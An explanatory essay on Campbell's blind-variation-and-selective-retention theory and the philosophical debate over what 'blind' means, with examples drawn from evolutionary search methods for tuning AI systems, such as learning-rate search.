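# Blind variation and selective retention in evolutionary search over AI systems

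## Campbell's model and how an evolutionary search works

An evolutionary search solves a problem by producing many candidate solutions, scoring them, and building new candidates from those that scored well. Engineers apply it to AI systems in several forms. In population-based training, many neural networks train at once while weak ones copy strong ones and a program randomly changes their settings. Architecture search looks automatically for a neural network's design. In code evolution, a language model rewrites programs, and its later prompts include the better ones. None of these methods requires anyone to understand why a winning candidate wins, which raises the question of whether people can rely on a result chosen for its score when nobody knows why it works.

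In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell (1916–1996) published a paper arguing that all real discovery, whether by evolving species, learning animals or scientists, comes from trying variants without knowing which will work and keeping those that do. He called this process blind variation and selective retention. Whether it describes what engineers do with AI systems depends heavily on the meaning of "blind", a word Campbell later tried to replace.

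### The 1960 model

Campbell asked how the line of ancestors from something like a virus to a modern physicist gained an enormous amount of knowledge about its surroundings when no outside party supplied it. If every gain had been a wise anticipation, the ancestors would only have been using knowledge they already had, and there would be no gain to explain. Campbell concluded that the real gains came from explorations "going beyond the limits of foresight or prescience, and in this sense blind". The explorations that succeeded began as blind as those that failed. The environment each one met determined which succeeded, so whatever survives carries information about that environment. The journal Evolution and Cognition reprinted this reasoning in 1997 as part of Campbell's last paper, which he left half edited when he died.

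Campbell thought three conditions were necessary: something that introduces variation, "a consistent selection process", and something that preserves and reproduces the selected variations. Selection has to be consistent because if the test keeps changing, the gains from one round are worthless in the next. Campbell restated the model in a 1974 essay on evolutionary epistemology, written for a volume on the philosopher Karl Popper. He added that generating variants and preserving them are "inherently at odds", so any working system has to compromise on both (quoted in Cziko, 1995, *The Development and Functioning of Thought*). A system has to copy imperfectly to produce anything new, but it loses what it had if it changes everything.

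Campbell held that this model underlies "all genuine increases in knowledge", and in his last paper he called the claim a dogma. The label is fair. Simonton (2013), a psychologist who defends the theory, points out in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* that Campbell offered neither data nor a formal proof, and that most of the 1960 article quotes philosophers whose views fitted his own.

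### Shortcuts and vicarious selectors

Most problem solving does not look blind. In one of Cziko's examples, a mechanic ignores the muffler when the engine will not start. Similarly, a physician rules out most diseases from the symptoms. Campbell accepted that people use knowledge to shorten a search in this way, but he held that each such shortcut is itself an earlier discovery, "containing wisdom about the environment achieved originally by blind variation" and selective retention. On this view, the mechanic's sense of where to look goes back to people who had to inspect engines without it. Campbell also held that using the shortcut still involves blind variation and selection at some level, but in a medium where trials take less effort.

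Cziko uses the example of a blind man trying to get out of an unfamiliar house to show how a different medium can make search safer and easier. With only his hands, the man must feel his way along the walls and may fall down the stairs. With a cane, he knows no more about where the door is, but a wrong try leads to a tap instead of a fall. An infrared device that turns distance into pitch would let him sweep the whole room without taking a step. Reddy (2011), in *Evolutionary Epistemology of Donald T Campbell*, similarly describes bat echolocation as a blind sweep of sound waves, in which returning echoes replace collisions with the cave wall.

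Campbell called these substitutes vicarious. A vicarious selector is stored knowledge that screens variants in place of a test against the world. Pain, for example, discourages roughly the same behaviours that natural selection once eliminated by killing the animal, but it leaves the animal alive to try something else. In Reddy's account, criteria that were once external to the organism have moved inside it as the senses of pleasure and pain.

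The 1974 essay arranged the substitutes in a hierarchy. At the lowest level, genes vary and organisms are selected by whether they survive. The next level is problem solving without memory, as when a paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims blindly until it meets food. The levels above it are echolocation and vision, then habit and instinct, then thought about a visible scene, then thought from memory, as when someone in a piano showroom imagines the piano against each wall of their living room. Imitation, language, culture and science complete the list. Cziko counts eleven levels and Reddy ten, depending on whether genetic adaptation gets a number. The hierarchy is nested because the selectors must also come from somewhere. Principia Cybernetica's *Evolutionary Epistemology* explains that a retained selector can itself vary and be selected by another selector at a higher level.

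Vicarious selectors work faster than selection by life and death, and often more precisely, but their link to reality is less direct. Reddy says this of pleasure and pain, and also reports Campbell's view that the criteria by which cultures select their practices could easily become dysfunctional when the environment changes. An engineered search has the same weakness, because its evaluator, the program or measurement that scores each variant, is a vicarious selector that stands in for performance in use. Campbell's later law that social indicators become less reliable once decisions depend on them concerns the same gap. Campbell also came to stress that the thing a belief is about is never the belief's only selector. His example was a mosaic of a street scene, which depends on the size of the stones and the colours available as well as on the street. A score likewise depends on how the engineer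 set up the measurement as well as on the task.

### The search loop

An evolutionary search repeats a short loop. For example, it can tune a learning rate, the number that sets how far each training step moves a neural network's weights. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high and slow if it is too low. Suppose an engineer wants a good rate for a network that sorts photographs. The figures in this example are invented.

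1. Start with two rates, 0.03 and 0.003.
2. Vary them. The program copies each rate and flips a coin to decide whether to double or halve the copy. Say this gives 0.015 and 0.006.
3. Score all four. The program trains one network at each rate for an hour and counts its mistakes on photographs that were not in the training set: 14% at 0.03, 11% at 0.015, 9% at 0.003 and 8% at 0.006.
4. Keep the best two, 0.006 and 0.003, and drop the others.
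5. Repeat from step 2 with the survivors until the scores stop improving or the money runs out.

In Campbell's terms, the coin flips are the source of variation, and the starting values supply the first variants. Scoring the rates and letting only two survive is the selection process, and using the same test photographs every time helps keep it consistent. Keeping the survivors and copying them into the next round is the means of preservation. Repeating these steps lets each round build on the last. Cziko (1995), in *Universal Selection Theory*, compares a single round of selection to standing outside a locked room with ten keys and nothing else to try if none of them fits. Cumulative selection makes new keys from the ones that came closest to fitting.

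The size of the change sets the balance between preserving and generating, which Campbell described as being in conflict. If the program multiplied or divided each copy by a thousand, the copies would have almost nothing in common with the rates it had kept. With changes of 1%, it would need more than 230 rounds in the same direction to raise a rate tenfold.

How well the loop works also depends on the problem. Cziko gives the example of a farmer looking for the amount of fertiliser that produces the best crop. Yields rise to one broad peak and then fall, so each trial helps show where to look next. A drug for high blood pressure might instead work a little at a low dose, hardly at all at a medium dose and best at a high one. A search that only accepts small improvements can get stuck at the low dose. It can reach the high dose by jumping blindly to a very different dose, or by starting with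 a population spread widely enough that some member begins near the higher peak.

When the loop stops, the engineer has a learning rate of 0.006 but no explanation of why it beats 0.015. On Campbell's reasoning, the number still carries information about the conditions that selected it, which here are one network, one set of photographs and an hour of training. A lower rate might win with a week of training, and the engineer could not have learned that from this search. So the result is probably good for conditions like those of the test, but the score does not show how far beyond them it holds.

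Campbell thought that a history of selection was not enough to justify a result. In his last paper, he argued that the evolutionary model of science does nothing to justify scientific beliefs, because the same pattern of variation, selection and reproduction fitted the Appalachian churches his relatives attended. He thought it also had to be plausible that the thing a belief is about had helped select that belief.

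### Three senses of "blind"

Campbell never defined blindness exactly. In 1960 he gave what he called connotations of the word. One was that variations should be "independent of the environmental conditions of the occasion of their occurrence". Another was that a correct trial should be no more likely at one point in a series than at another, and no more likely than an incorrect one. Reddy lists a further connotation, that a trial should not use the direction of the previous error. Simonton attributes much of the later dispute to this imprecision, and has since proposed a formula for how "sighted" a variation is. In the 1970s, Campbell tried to fix the problem by replacing "blind" with "unjustified". Simonton (2022) writes in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that the new term was never widely adopted, and that Campbell never required variations to be random.

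The philosopher Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings:

- Undirected variation is the biologist's sense. A variant's usefulness has no influence on its chance of appearing.
- Unjustified variation is Campbell's later sense. Nobody knows in advance whether the variant will succeed, even if something guided its production.
- Random variation comes about by chance and, in the strict sense, makes all variants equally likely.

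For the biologist's sense Kronfeldner takes over a test from another philosopher, Elliott Sober. Take two variants, A and a. Let u be the probability of a mutation from A to a, let v be the probability of a mutation from a back to A, and let w stand for fitness. Mutation is directed if two things hold:

- u > v
- u > v *because* w(a) > w(A)

If either fails, the mutation is undirected.

The learning rates show why the word "because" is needed. Let A be 0.003 and a be 0.006, which scored better. With a fair coin, the program is as likely to double 0.003 as to halve 0.006, so u and v are both 0.5 and the variation is undirected. If the coin is loaded to double 80% of the time, u is 0.8 and v is 0.2, but the coin would be loaded the same way if 0.006 were the worse rate. The variation is therefore still undirected, although it is no longer random in the strict sense. Real mutation resembles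 the loaded coin. Some stretches of a genome mutate more often than others, and ultraviolet light raises the mutation rate, but neither effect depends on what would help the organism. If the program instead checks which direction has been reducing the mistakes and favors that direction, u exceeds v because 0.006 does better, and the variation is directed.

Inheritance can make variation look directed when it isn't. After a few rounds, most candidates are close to 0.006, so good rates turn up more often than they did at the start. This happens because of earlier selection, and the coin flip that makes the next change still doesn't depend on which neighbour is better. Kronfeldner draws a similar distinction in biology. A species that already has half a wing is unlikely to produce an arm in its place. This narrows what selection has to work on, but the limit comes from past environments. Variation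 would be directed only if the current environment influenced which variants appear.

This influence is called coupling, the degree to which the factors that decide selection also affect which variants are produced. It runs from zero to 100%. At 100%, every new variant is already the right one, so selection eliminates none of them. Kronfeldner identifies this case with Lamarck's idea that the environment induces useful traits directly. The two main senses of "blind" differ in how much coupling they allow. The biologist's sense allows none and treats any coupled variation as more or less directed, while the later Campbell's sense allows any amount below 100%. A search with partial coupling, where guidance helps but can fail, is therefore blind only in Campbell's later sense. Kronfeldner prefers the biologist's sense, and on that basis denies that scientists form their hypotheses blindly.

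| How the next learning rate comes about | Coupling | Random? | Undirected? | Unjustified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A draw from a list, every value equally likely | Zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A coin loaded towards doubling, whatever the scores | Zero | No | Yes | Yes |
| A scan of the list from lowest to highest | Zero | No | Yes | Yes |
| A step that leans the way the scores last improved | Partial | No | No | Yes |
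| A formula that gives the best rate outright | Full | No | No | No |

The scan is the row that people most often get wrong, because such an orderly method hardly seems blind. Cziko gives a clearer example, in which a thief has a stolen bank card but doesn't know the four-digit code. The thief can try 0000, then 0001, and so on to 9999. Nothing about this order is random, but the search is still blind, because the order has nothing to do with which code is right and a failed try gives no hint about what to try next. If all codes are equally likely, the scan takes about 5,000 tries on average, as would trying the 10,000 numbers in shuffled order. Drawing numbers at random and forgetting the failures would take about 10,000. The scan needs fewer tries because it never repeats a number, which requires no knowledge of the right code. If the thief instead starts with likely birthdays because owners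 tend to choose them, there is some coupling and the search is directed, although the thief still has to try each number to find out whether it works.

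## The view that all discovery needs blind variation

Campbell's defenders argue that trying an idea adds knowledge only if, as far as the person knew, it could have failed. Someone who solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula may check the arithmetic, but this only catches slips, because mathematicians settled long ago that the formula works. In 2013 Simonton called this kind of testing "quality control". The defenders conclude that anyone who gains knowledge must at some point have tried something without knowing whether it would work, and such a trial is blind in Campbell's later sense of "unjustified".

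The argument also answers a puzzle from Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can acquire knowledge without already having some. On Campbell's model, the searcher needs only a way to tell good candidates from bad ones, not the answer in advance. The thief with the stolen bank card doesn't know the code, but can tell when a guess is right because the cash machine accepts it.

Expertise still has value on this view. When James Watson used molecular models to work out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he had only four possible arrangements to try and knew that one of them had to fit. Simonton puts his prior knowledge at about one in four for each arrangement, so Watson still had to try them. A geologist who is 90% sure of finding oil also learns something by drilling. The argument's strength is that it covers even very well-informed guesses, but it shows only that discovery involves uncertainty and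 leaves open how much guidance went into the guess.

Simonton thinks that people often have to choose their methods blindly too, and cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all optimization algorithms do equally well on average across all possible problems. But people face only a small fraction of those problems, so one method can still be reliably better than another on the problems that come up.

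### Simonton's formulas

Campbell never defined creativity, and Simonton argues that a definition would have let him prove that creative ideas must be partly blind. The proof describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1, all taken from the point of view of the person who has the idea:

- The generation probability, p, is how readily the idea comes to mind. It is 1 for an idea that comes at once and 0 for one that comes only after a break from the problem.
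- The utility, u, is how well the idea turns out to work. Thomas Edison's light-bulb filament had to meet several specifications, so u for a given filament could be the share that it met.
- The prior knowledge of utility, v, is how well the person knew u beforehand. It is 0 for ignorance, about 0.5 for an educated guess and 1 for full expertise.

An idea is original to the extent that it was unlikely to come up (1 − p), and surprising to the extent that the person did not know its utility (1 − v). Simonton requires a creative idea to be original, useful and surprising, much as the US Patent Office asks that an invention be new, useful and nonobvious. Creativity, c, is the product of the three:

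c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Sightedness, s, is the product of the original numbers:

s = p × u × v

Simonton's example is an idea that was unlikely to come up (p = 0.1) and works nearly as well as possible (u = 0.9). The person had a hunch that it would work (v = 0.5), so its creativity is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405. With no hunch (v = 0), its creativity would be 0.81. For the quadratic formula, p, u and v are all 1, so c = 0 × 1 × 0 = 0 and s = 1.

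| Idea | p | u | v | c | s | 1 − s | 1 − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine use of a formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Simonton's example | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.955 | 0.5 |
| Half-expected idea that works | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Lucky guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Theory already known to be false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Discovery by pure accident | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

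The last two columns give two measures of blindness. In 2013 Simonton used 1 − s. By 2022 he had switched to v alone, so an idea is blinder the closer v is to 0. He calls this definition the most elegant and arguably the closest to Campbell's intention. It corrects a problem in the row for a known falsehood. No chemist today would explain a reaction by phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. The older measure makes that idea completely blind because p and u are both 0, even though the chemist knows that it fails. Prior knowledge is also the only difference between a lucky guess and expertise, since both have p = u = 1.

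Even Simonton, a committed defender of blind variation, doesn't think that a good result completes a discovery. If a chemist makes a lucky guess by trying a common catalyst in a new reaction, and it works but the chemist has no idea why, Simonton thinks the chemist should find out, because the success may be a fluke that depends on unreliable circumstances. The engineer whose search ended at a learning rate of 0.006 is in much the same position, after many tries instead of one.

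The numbers also depend on who had the idea. Two people independently invented the Pelton water wheel, one by adapting an earlier device and the other after a lucky accident. The wheels were identical, but only the second inventor was surprised, so only the second scores highly. Anyone who uses the formula to score an AI system's proposals therefore has to decide whose prior knowledge counts.

### Is the theory true by definition?

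The need for blindness follows because neither 1 − p nor u can be more than 1, so c can never be more than 1 − v. An idea with a creativity of 0.41 must have had a v of 0.59 or less, and a perfectly creative idea must have had a v of 0. The proof is sound, but it works because Simonton put 1 − v into the definition of c. Someone who doesn't think creativity requires surprise has no reason to accept the conclusion.

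Simonton raised this worry himself in 2013, when he asked whether the theory had become like the statement that all bachelors are unmarried men, which is true but has no empirical content. He answered that a graph of bachelors against unmarried men would be a single dot, whereas a graph of creativity against sightedness has an informative shape. Highly sighted ideas all have low creativity, while blind ones range from worthless to brilliant, though very few are brilliant. A simulation of 10,000 random combinations of p, u and v produced this pattern.

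This reply seems weak, because the pattern comes from the formulas too. For any s, the highest possible c is (1 − √s)², which an idea reaches when u = 1 and p = v. The simulation drew numbers at random and did not measure anyone's actual ideas, so its result may be informative as mathematics but is not evidence about how people make discoveries.

Simonton's other reply is to drop v from both formulas, which leaves c = (1 − p) × u and s = p × u. Raising p still lowers creativity and raises sightedness, but s no longer depends on what anyone knew. Simonton points out that someone who always calls heads would count as sighted if the coin happened to favor heads, and he takes this as a reason to keep v. Without v, the formulas also can't support Campbell, because they amount only to the claim that original ideas are improbable.

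One further assumption could close the gap. Simonton holds that a rational person who knows an idea will work thinks of it first, so p must be near 1 whenever u and v are. If so, no idea already known to be useful can be original, and the definition of creativity doesn't need to include surprise. But one of his own examples casts doubt on this assumption. The equation x² + 4x + 5 = 0 has the roots −2 + i and −2 − i, where i is the square root of −1. Simonton allows that such roots may be strikingly original, yet the quadratic formula guarantees that they are correct. He says they aren't surprising, but that stops them from being creative only if creativity requires surprise.

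Many researchers don't require it. Simonton acknowledges that the "standard definition" of creativity in psychology requires only originality and effectiveness, and *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) scores the output of language models as novelty multiplied by quality. So Campbell's claim looks right if discovery means finding out something one did not know, but it is much less secure for making new and useful things, which is usually what an engineer wants from a search.

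### Predictions and the equal-odds rule

Simonton offers two predictions to give the theory some empirical content. A blind search should usually produce many failures before a success. And when ideas come one after another, their order should have little relation to their quality, so a creator will sometimes return to an early idea after trying several others. He finds both patterns in Pablo Picasso's sketches for the painting *Guernica*. He accepts that single cases can't confirm the theory, and calls for a large and representative sample of well-documented creative episodes. He would count the theory as false for exceptional creativity if highly creative people typically got their best ideas on the first try.

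That test is fair only if researchers choose the creative episodes by a standard other than surprise, such as the work's reputation. Otherwise a defender could dismiss every first-try success as expertise or luck. The order of tries can also mislead when later tries build on earlier ones. In the learning-rate search, scores rise through selection and inheritance even when the changes are undirected. A test for blindness there would have to check whether the changes to any one parent are biased towards better learning rates.

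Simonton also counts the success of genetic algorithms, which recombine and mutate candidate solutions on a computer, as a "proof of concept". Their success shows that chance variation plus selection can solve real problems, but it is not evidence for Campbell's claim that nothing else can.

The best-known evidence comes from careers. In 1985 Simonton applied Campbell's model to finished works instead of single thoughts, which led to what he later called the equal-odds rule: on average, each work that a person produces has the same chance of becoming a hit. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write the rule as an equation. If T is the number of works and H the number of hits, then

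H = ρT + a chance term

where ρ is the hit rate. The rule also implies that a person's hit rate, H/T, has no correlation with T. People who produce more get more hits, but a typical work of theirs is no better.

The evidence is mixed. Forthmann and Dumas reanalysed data on 50 American neurosurgeons and found that the equal-odds model predicted citations better than an ordinary regression line, but the sample was small and everyone in it was eminent. The surgeons also differed a good deal, which the rule permits as long as the differences are unrelated to output. One of them, Elsberg, was on an earlier list of the ten most creative but ranked 42nd of the 50 once the model accounted for the number of papers.

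Studies of timing partly support the rule. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports, based on thousands of careers, that a person's biggest hit falls at a random point in their career. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) confirms that each hit, considered alone, is randomly timed for artists, film directors and scientists, but also finds that a person's hits fall closer together than the rule can explain. However, the psychologists Hass and Weisberg found that five songwriters improved. According to Pacific Standard's *You Can’t Hurry Greatness*, the quality of their songs rose over the first 10 to 20 years, and George Gershwin's hit rate peaked in year 18, after 262 songs.

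Ability seems to matter even where a chance model fits. Forthmann, Weiss and Goecke (2025), in *A cognitive interpretation is not at odds with equal odds*, analysed creative thinking in two groups, one of 462 people and one of 331. They judged that the chance model fit suitably only in the second group. In that group, working memory explained about 21% of the variation in originality after they corrected for how many ideas people had.

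By 2022 Simonton no longer accepted the rule as a test of Campbell's theory, and wrote that his own switch from thoughts to works had never had a real justification. A finished work contains many ideas that have already survived selection, and other people decide whether it is a hit. Campbell never claimed a constant hit rate. Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues, in *Strict Equal Odds*, still see "strong heuristic value" in the rule as a baseline for studying output and quality. But if Simonton is right about what the rule measures, Campbell's theory is neither weakened by the songwriters' improvement nor supported by the random timing of hits.

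### Why scientists guess well

An obvious objection is that scientists' guesses are too good to be blind. In *Where Guesses Come From*, the philosophers Stein and Lipton (1989) give the example of an astronomer, whose new conjectures are usually about astronomy and not some unrelated subject. They defend Campbell by arguing that some guesses are blind and look guided only because nobody sees the failures. Other guesses are guided, they argue, but the rules that guide them mostly come from earlier blind guessing, as Campbell said of shortcuts.

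To show how hidden failures can mislead, they borrow an example of a swindle from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, given here with invented figures. A swindler writes to 1,600 gamblers, telling 800 that a team will win its next match and the other 800 that it will lose. After the match, the swindler drops everyone who got the wrong tip, sends half of the remaining 800 one prediction for the next match and the other half the opposite, and repeats this for later matches. After four matches, 100 people have received four correct tips, and the swindler offers them a fifth for a fee. The swindler knew nothing about the matches, but these 100 gamblers never saw the tips that failed, so the record looks to them like foresight.

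Stein and Lipton suggest several ways a scientist's failures could go unseen in this way. The scientist may have run through the alternatives unconsciously, or considered them and forgotten, or hit on the theory by luck and then made up a justification for colleagues. Some of the testimony Simonton collects fits this idea. The physicist Michael Faraday wrote that even in the most successful cases, fewer than a tenth of an investigator's suggestions and hopes come true, and that the world hears little of the rest. The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge claimed to have composed *Kubla Khan* whole in an opium reverie, but the surviving evidence contradicts his story.

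The swindle is a good reason to ask how many attempts failed before drawing conclusions from a run of successes. Someone who sees only the best program from a search of thousands is in the same position as the gamblers. But the swindle doesn't establish that scientists guess blindly, because a person picking at random from all conceivable hypotheses would be very unlikely to succeed even one time in ten.

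Stein and Lipton agree that hidden failures can't fully explain discovery, and think it "wild" to suppose that Johannes Kepler found the laws of planetary motion that way. Biologists had a similar problem with wings, since the chance of all the necessary mutations happening at once is negligible. They proposed that a half-wing came first and survived because it was useful for something else, perhaps trapping insects. They call such a structure a preadaptation, without implying that anything foresaw its later use.

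In Stein and Lipton's account, heuristics play the same role in thought. They define a heuristic as anything that restricts which hypotheses a person produces. For example, a chemist puzzled by one compound starts from explanations that worked for similar compounds. When a theory fails, scientists look for a replacement that stays as close to it as the data allow. Scientists also model new solutions on an accepted one in their field, which the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called an exemplar.

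One heuristic can rest on another. People who lose their keys check their coat pocket because they often leave them there. This rests on a broader rule that lost things tend to be in their usual places, which in turn rests on the assumption that the past is a guide to the future. Stein and Lipton hold that every such chain must end in a blind guess or in something innate.

Many of Campbell's followers explain innate heuristics by natural selection, which itself relies on blind variation in genes. Stein and Lipton reject this move because it would make the theory trivial. If a species were born with every belief it would ever hold, the theory would still count those beliefs as products of blind variation. They therefore restrict their claim to acquired heuristics, and accept that it would fail if all heuristics were innate. They have good reason to think most are not, since many are specific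 to a single field and change much faster than genes do.

Stein and Lipton's best argument that acquired heuristics start blind comes from Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions. When a field's exemplars stop working, scientists have to look for new ones without the old ones to guide them. Afterwards, the field presents its earlier research as if it had led up to the new exemplars, which hides the blind search. This is plausible, but it depends on Kuhn being right. Stein and Lipton also don't trace any particular heuristic back to a blind guess, and their examples of the chemist and the lost keys are hypothetical.

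The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that theories, unlike genes, have people trying to improve them. Stein and Lipton reply that this intention either has no effect on which ideas come up or restricts them, in which case it is one more heuristic. This definition of a heuristic is so broad that no form of guidance could count against their view, so their defense depends entirely on where the heuristics came from. But a heuristic steers the chemist towards likely explanations equally well whether or not earlier chemists found it by blind trial, and critics such as Kronfeldner think this present guidance determines whether a guess is blind.

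## The view that guided variation breaks the model

In 1865 the German chemist August Kekulé proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. He already knew a great deal about how carbon bonds and how benzene reacts. Because of this knowledge he thought of some structures and not others, and he then used it to judge the ring. Kronfeldner treats this as a typical case of scientific discovery. She argues that it is not blind in the biologist's sense, because the knowledge Kekulé used to select the idea had also helped produce it. Variation and selection were therefore coupled, but only partially, since Kekulé could have been wrong and chance events may also have contributed to the idea.

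Nobody knows exactly what Kekulé was thinking, and Simonton has objected that a few historical cases can't settle the matter. Kronfeldner therefore adds evidence from psychology. Experts usually do better than novices on problems that need some creativity, and case studies suggest that even famous innovators study their field for about a decade before a breakthrough. Some mental processes that Simonton calls blind also depend on what a person knows. In spreading activation, for example, thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to recall, and which ones a person recalls depends on how their knowledge is organised. Computer programs seem to need guidance too. EURISKO, an early program meant to make discoveries in many fields, needed a lot of specialist knowledge to avoid producing mostly nonsense.

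Accidental discoveries are harder for Kronfeldner to explain. Alexander Fleming wasn't looking for penicillin when he found it. She replies that his training made him more likely to see that the mould could be useful, so the hypothesis was still guided. As she acknowledges, this reply works only if recognising the mould's value was part of forming the hypothesis. If it was part of selecting the hypothesis, penicillin seems to fit Campbell's view better.

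### Three attempts to reconcile guidance with Campbell

Campbell's defenders mostly accept that guesses are guided, and the philosopher Karl Popper did so as early as 1974. They argue that guidance is compatible with blind variation. Kronfeldner distinguishes three versions of this argument and rejects each for a different reason.

She uses "selectionist compatibility" for the claim that guided discovery is still a process of variation and selection as long as guesses can fail, because someone then has to test them. This condition rules out perfect foresight and Popper's main target, the idea that observation puts correct theories directly into the mind.

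Kronfeldner thinks this argument succeeds but makes the theory trivial, since nobody in the debate believes that scientists have perfect foresight. The theory also doesn't explain how Kekulé arrived at a ring, because it fits every mechanism psychologists have proposed, including analogy, mental imagery and memory. The claim that ideas arise without direction would have been far more informative, but she thinks it is false. Her objection is convincing against a theory of how people think, but weaker against Campbell's theory of knowledge, which is partly about why a guess has to survive a test before anyone can rely on it.

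Bias compatibility is the argument Stein and Lipton made with the half-wing, that past selection limits what can appear next in evolution as well as in science, so guided guesses don't set science apart. Kronfeldner replies that this confuses the effects of past selection with the influence of present selection. Tall trees favor giraffes with long necks, but they don't make mutations for them more likely, and they aren't a product of earlier selection among giraffes. A scientist's knowledge is a product of earlier selection among ideas, and it helps the scientist both produce the next idea and judge it. Past selection can explain why Kekulé knew so much chemistry, but only this coupling explains how his knowledge led him towards promising structures.

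This seems right as a reply to Stein and Lipton, but it doesn't refute Campbell's historical claim that the knowledge behind a good guess first came from blind trials.

Hidden-chaos compatibility is the view that blind variation happens in the unconscious. The mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested in 1908 that the unconscious mind combines ideas blindly, and that only the promising combinations reach awareness. Simonton developed this suggestion in a theory he published in 1988. If the theory were correct, thought could involve undirected variation even though conscious guesses look guided.

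Poincaré admitted that he had no evidence that the unconscious shuffles ideas during a break from a problem. If it does, a longer break should make a sudden insight more likely. In experiments that Kronfeldner cites, the psychologist Colleen Seifert and colleagues found that the length of the break alone made no difference. People did better if they had first got stuck on the problem and then came across a chance clue during the break. This suggests that they fitted the clue into what they already knew, which is a guided process. Kronfeldner accepts that the result doesn't rule out hidden shuffling. She also argues that Simonton's career statistics can't show that it happens, because combining data from many different settings could produce a random pattern whatever happens in people's minds.

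By the end she calls large parts of the debate "much ado about nothing". Both sides agree that scientists make guided guesses that can fail, but they disagree about whether to call such guesses blind. Dietrich (2025), in *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture*, takes a similar view, saying that the choice of label depends on whether one is "a lumper or a splitter". A splitter takes any coupling as a reason to treat culture and biological evolution as different kinds of process. Dietrich, a neuroscientist, prefers to lump them together, arguing that blind evolution would sooner or later produce brains that search less blindly. He overstates the consensus when he reports that all parties now agree that people create by variation and selection with some coupling, because some critics deny that selection explains creative thought at all.

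### Does selection explain the improvement?

The psychologist Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, makes an objection that doesn't depend on what "blind" means. Natural selection explains why black moths become common on black trees. Moths vary in colour for reasons unrelated to the trees, and predators eat those that stand out. But suppose moths living on black trees tended to have black offspring. The population would darken even if predators ate moths of every colour equally often, and selection would explain little or none of the change. Gabora argues that creative thought is like this second case, because expertise and associations in memory bias people towards good ideas. She concludes that creative people generate a few possibilities intelligently instead of many blindly.

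In *Why Blind-Variation Selective-Retention is an Inappropriate Explanatory Framework for Creativity*, Gabora (2010) argues that selection is useful for explaining adaptation when nothing favors the production of good variants. When something does favor them, she doubts that Campbell's model offers more than ordinary two-stage theories, in which people generate ideas and then explore them.

It is unclear how much bias this objection allows. In 2011 Gabora wrote that biases must be negligible for selection to be the explanation. *Why Cognitive Science is Needed for a Viable Theoretical Framework* (2018) treats this as a matter of degree, with bias explaining the result to the extent that variation is not random. The second version is more plausible. Suppose a problem has a million conceivable answers and a scientist's knowledge narrows them to ten, of which one is right. That knowledge has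 eliminated nearly all the wrong answers, but without a test the scientist would still be wrong nine times out of ten.

Gabora's question also differs from Kronfeldner's. If a coin is loaded towards doubling the learning rate regardless of the scores, the variation is undirected by the biologist's definition. But if higher rates happen to work better, some of the improvement comes from the coin, and by Gabora's argument that part should be attributed to the bias.

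Gabora also doubts that ideas form a set of distinct, competing variants. Biologists can measure how closely two organisms are related, but any idea can combine with any other. Thoughts about cars might contribute to stop signs, toy trucks and songs about toy trucks, and she sees no principled way to say which of these are variants of which. *Distilling the Essence of an Evolutionary Process* (2013) adds that selection needs several distinct alternatives that exist at the same time, whereas in a train of thought each idea changes the standard for judging the next. In Gabora's example, a designer who can't think of a new kind of chair goes home and throws beanbags to his baby. The next day he understands the same drawing differently and realises that a large beanbag could fit the shape of a whole body.

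*Toward an Evolutionary-Predictive Foundation for Creativity* (2016) also distinguishes biological selection from selection in the everyday sense. Biological selection changes how common each variant is from one generation to the next. Someone choosing between two ideas selects only in the everyday sense, because they take the one that seems better, regardless of how common it is among the candidates.

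Gabora's last objection concerns inheritance. Children don't inherit what their parents acquired during life, such as a mother's tattoo, so biologists had to explain how species improve when each generation loses those changes. Selection explains this, but the same problem doesn't arise for ideas, because people pass on the changes they make to them. Ideas can therefore improve without selection, though selection can still contribute, since people can both pass on their changes and discard the ideas that fail.

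Most of these objections are weaker against an engineered search than against human thought. A program can record the parent of every candidate, keep many candidates at once and score them all with the same test. Gabora herself says that genetic algorithms embody the logic of natural selection. But her argument about bias applies to any search with guided proposals.

### Simonton's replies

Simonton replies that Campbell never based his theory on Darwin's. Campbell's 1960 article didn't cite Darwin, and the philosopher Alexander Bain had published a similar account of creativity in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*. Simonton admits that he caused some of the confusion by calling the theory Darwinian and treating "blind" as if it meant "random".

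This reply helps against Kronfeldner, who uses the biologist's definition of "blind" because she is testing an analogy with biology. She worries that defenders could otherwise define the word in whatever way makes the analogy work. If Campbell's theory doesn't need the analogy, it doesn't need that definition either. But that leaves the claim that people try ideas without knowing whether they will work, which she calls trivial. The reply also doesn't answer Gabora, who points out that the theory relies on variation and selection whether or not anyone calls it Darwinian. Its defenders still need to show that selection explains the improvement.

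Simonton also argues that a variant can be partly guided and partly blind. He compares this to eyesight, where someone with 20/200 vision is legally blind and someone with 20/150 vision is less blind. A half-expected idea that works can score 0.25 for both creativity and sightedness, and he concludes that it is equally guided and blind.

That makes sense if "blind" means "unjustified", but Kronfeldner already accepts that guidance comes in degrees. She uses "undirected" to mean having no guidance at all, much as "motionless" means having a speed of zero, so one undirected guess can't be more undirected than another. Showing that guesses are partly guided therefore doesn't count against her view.

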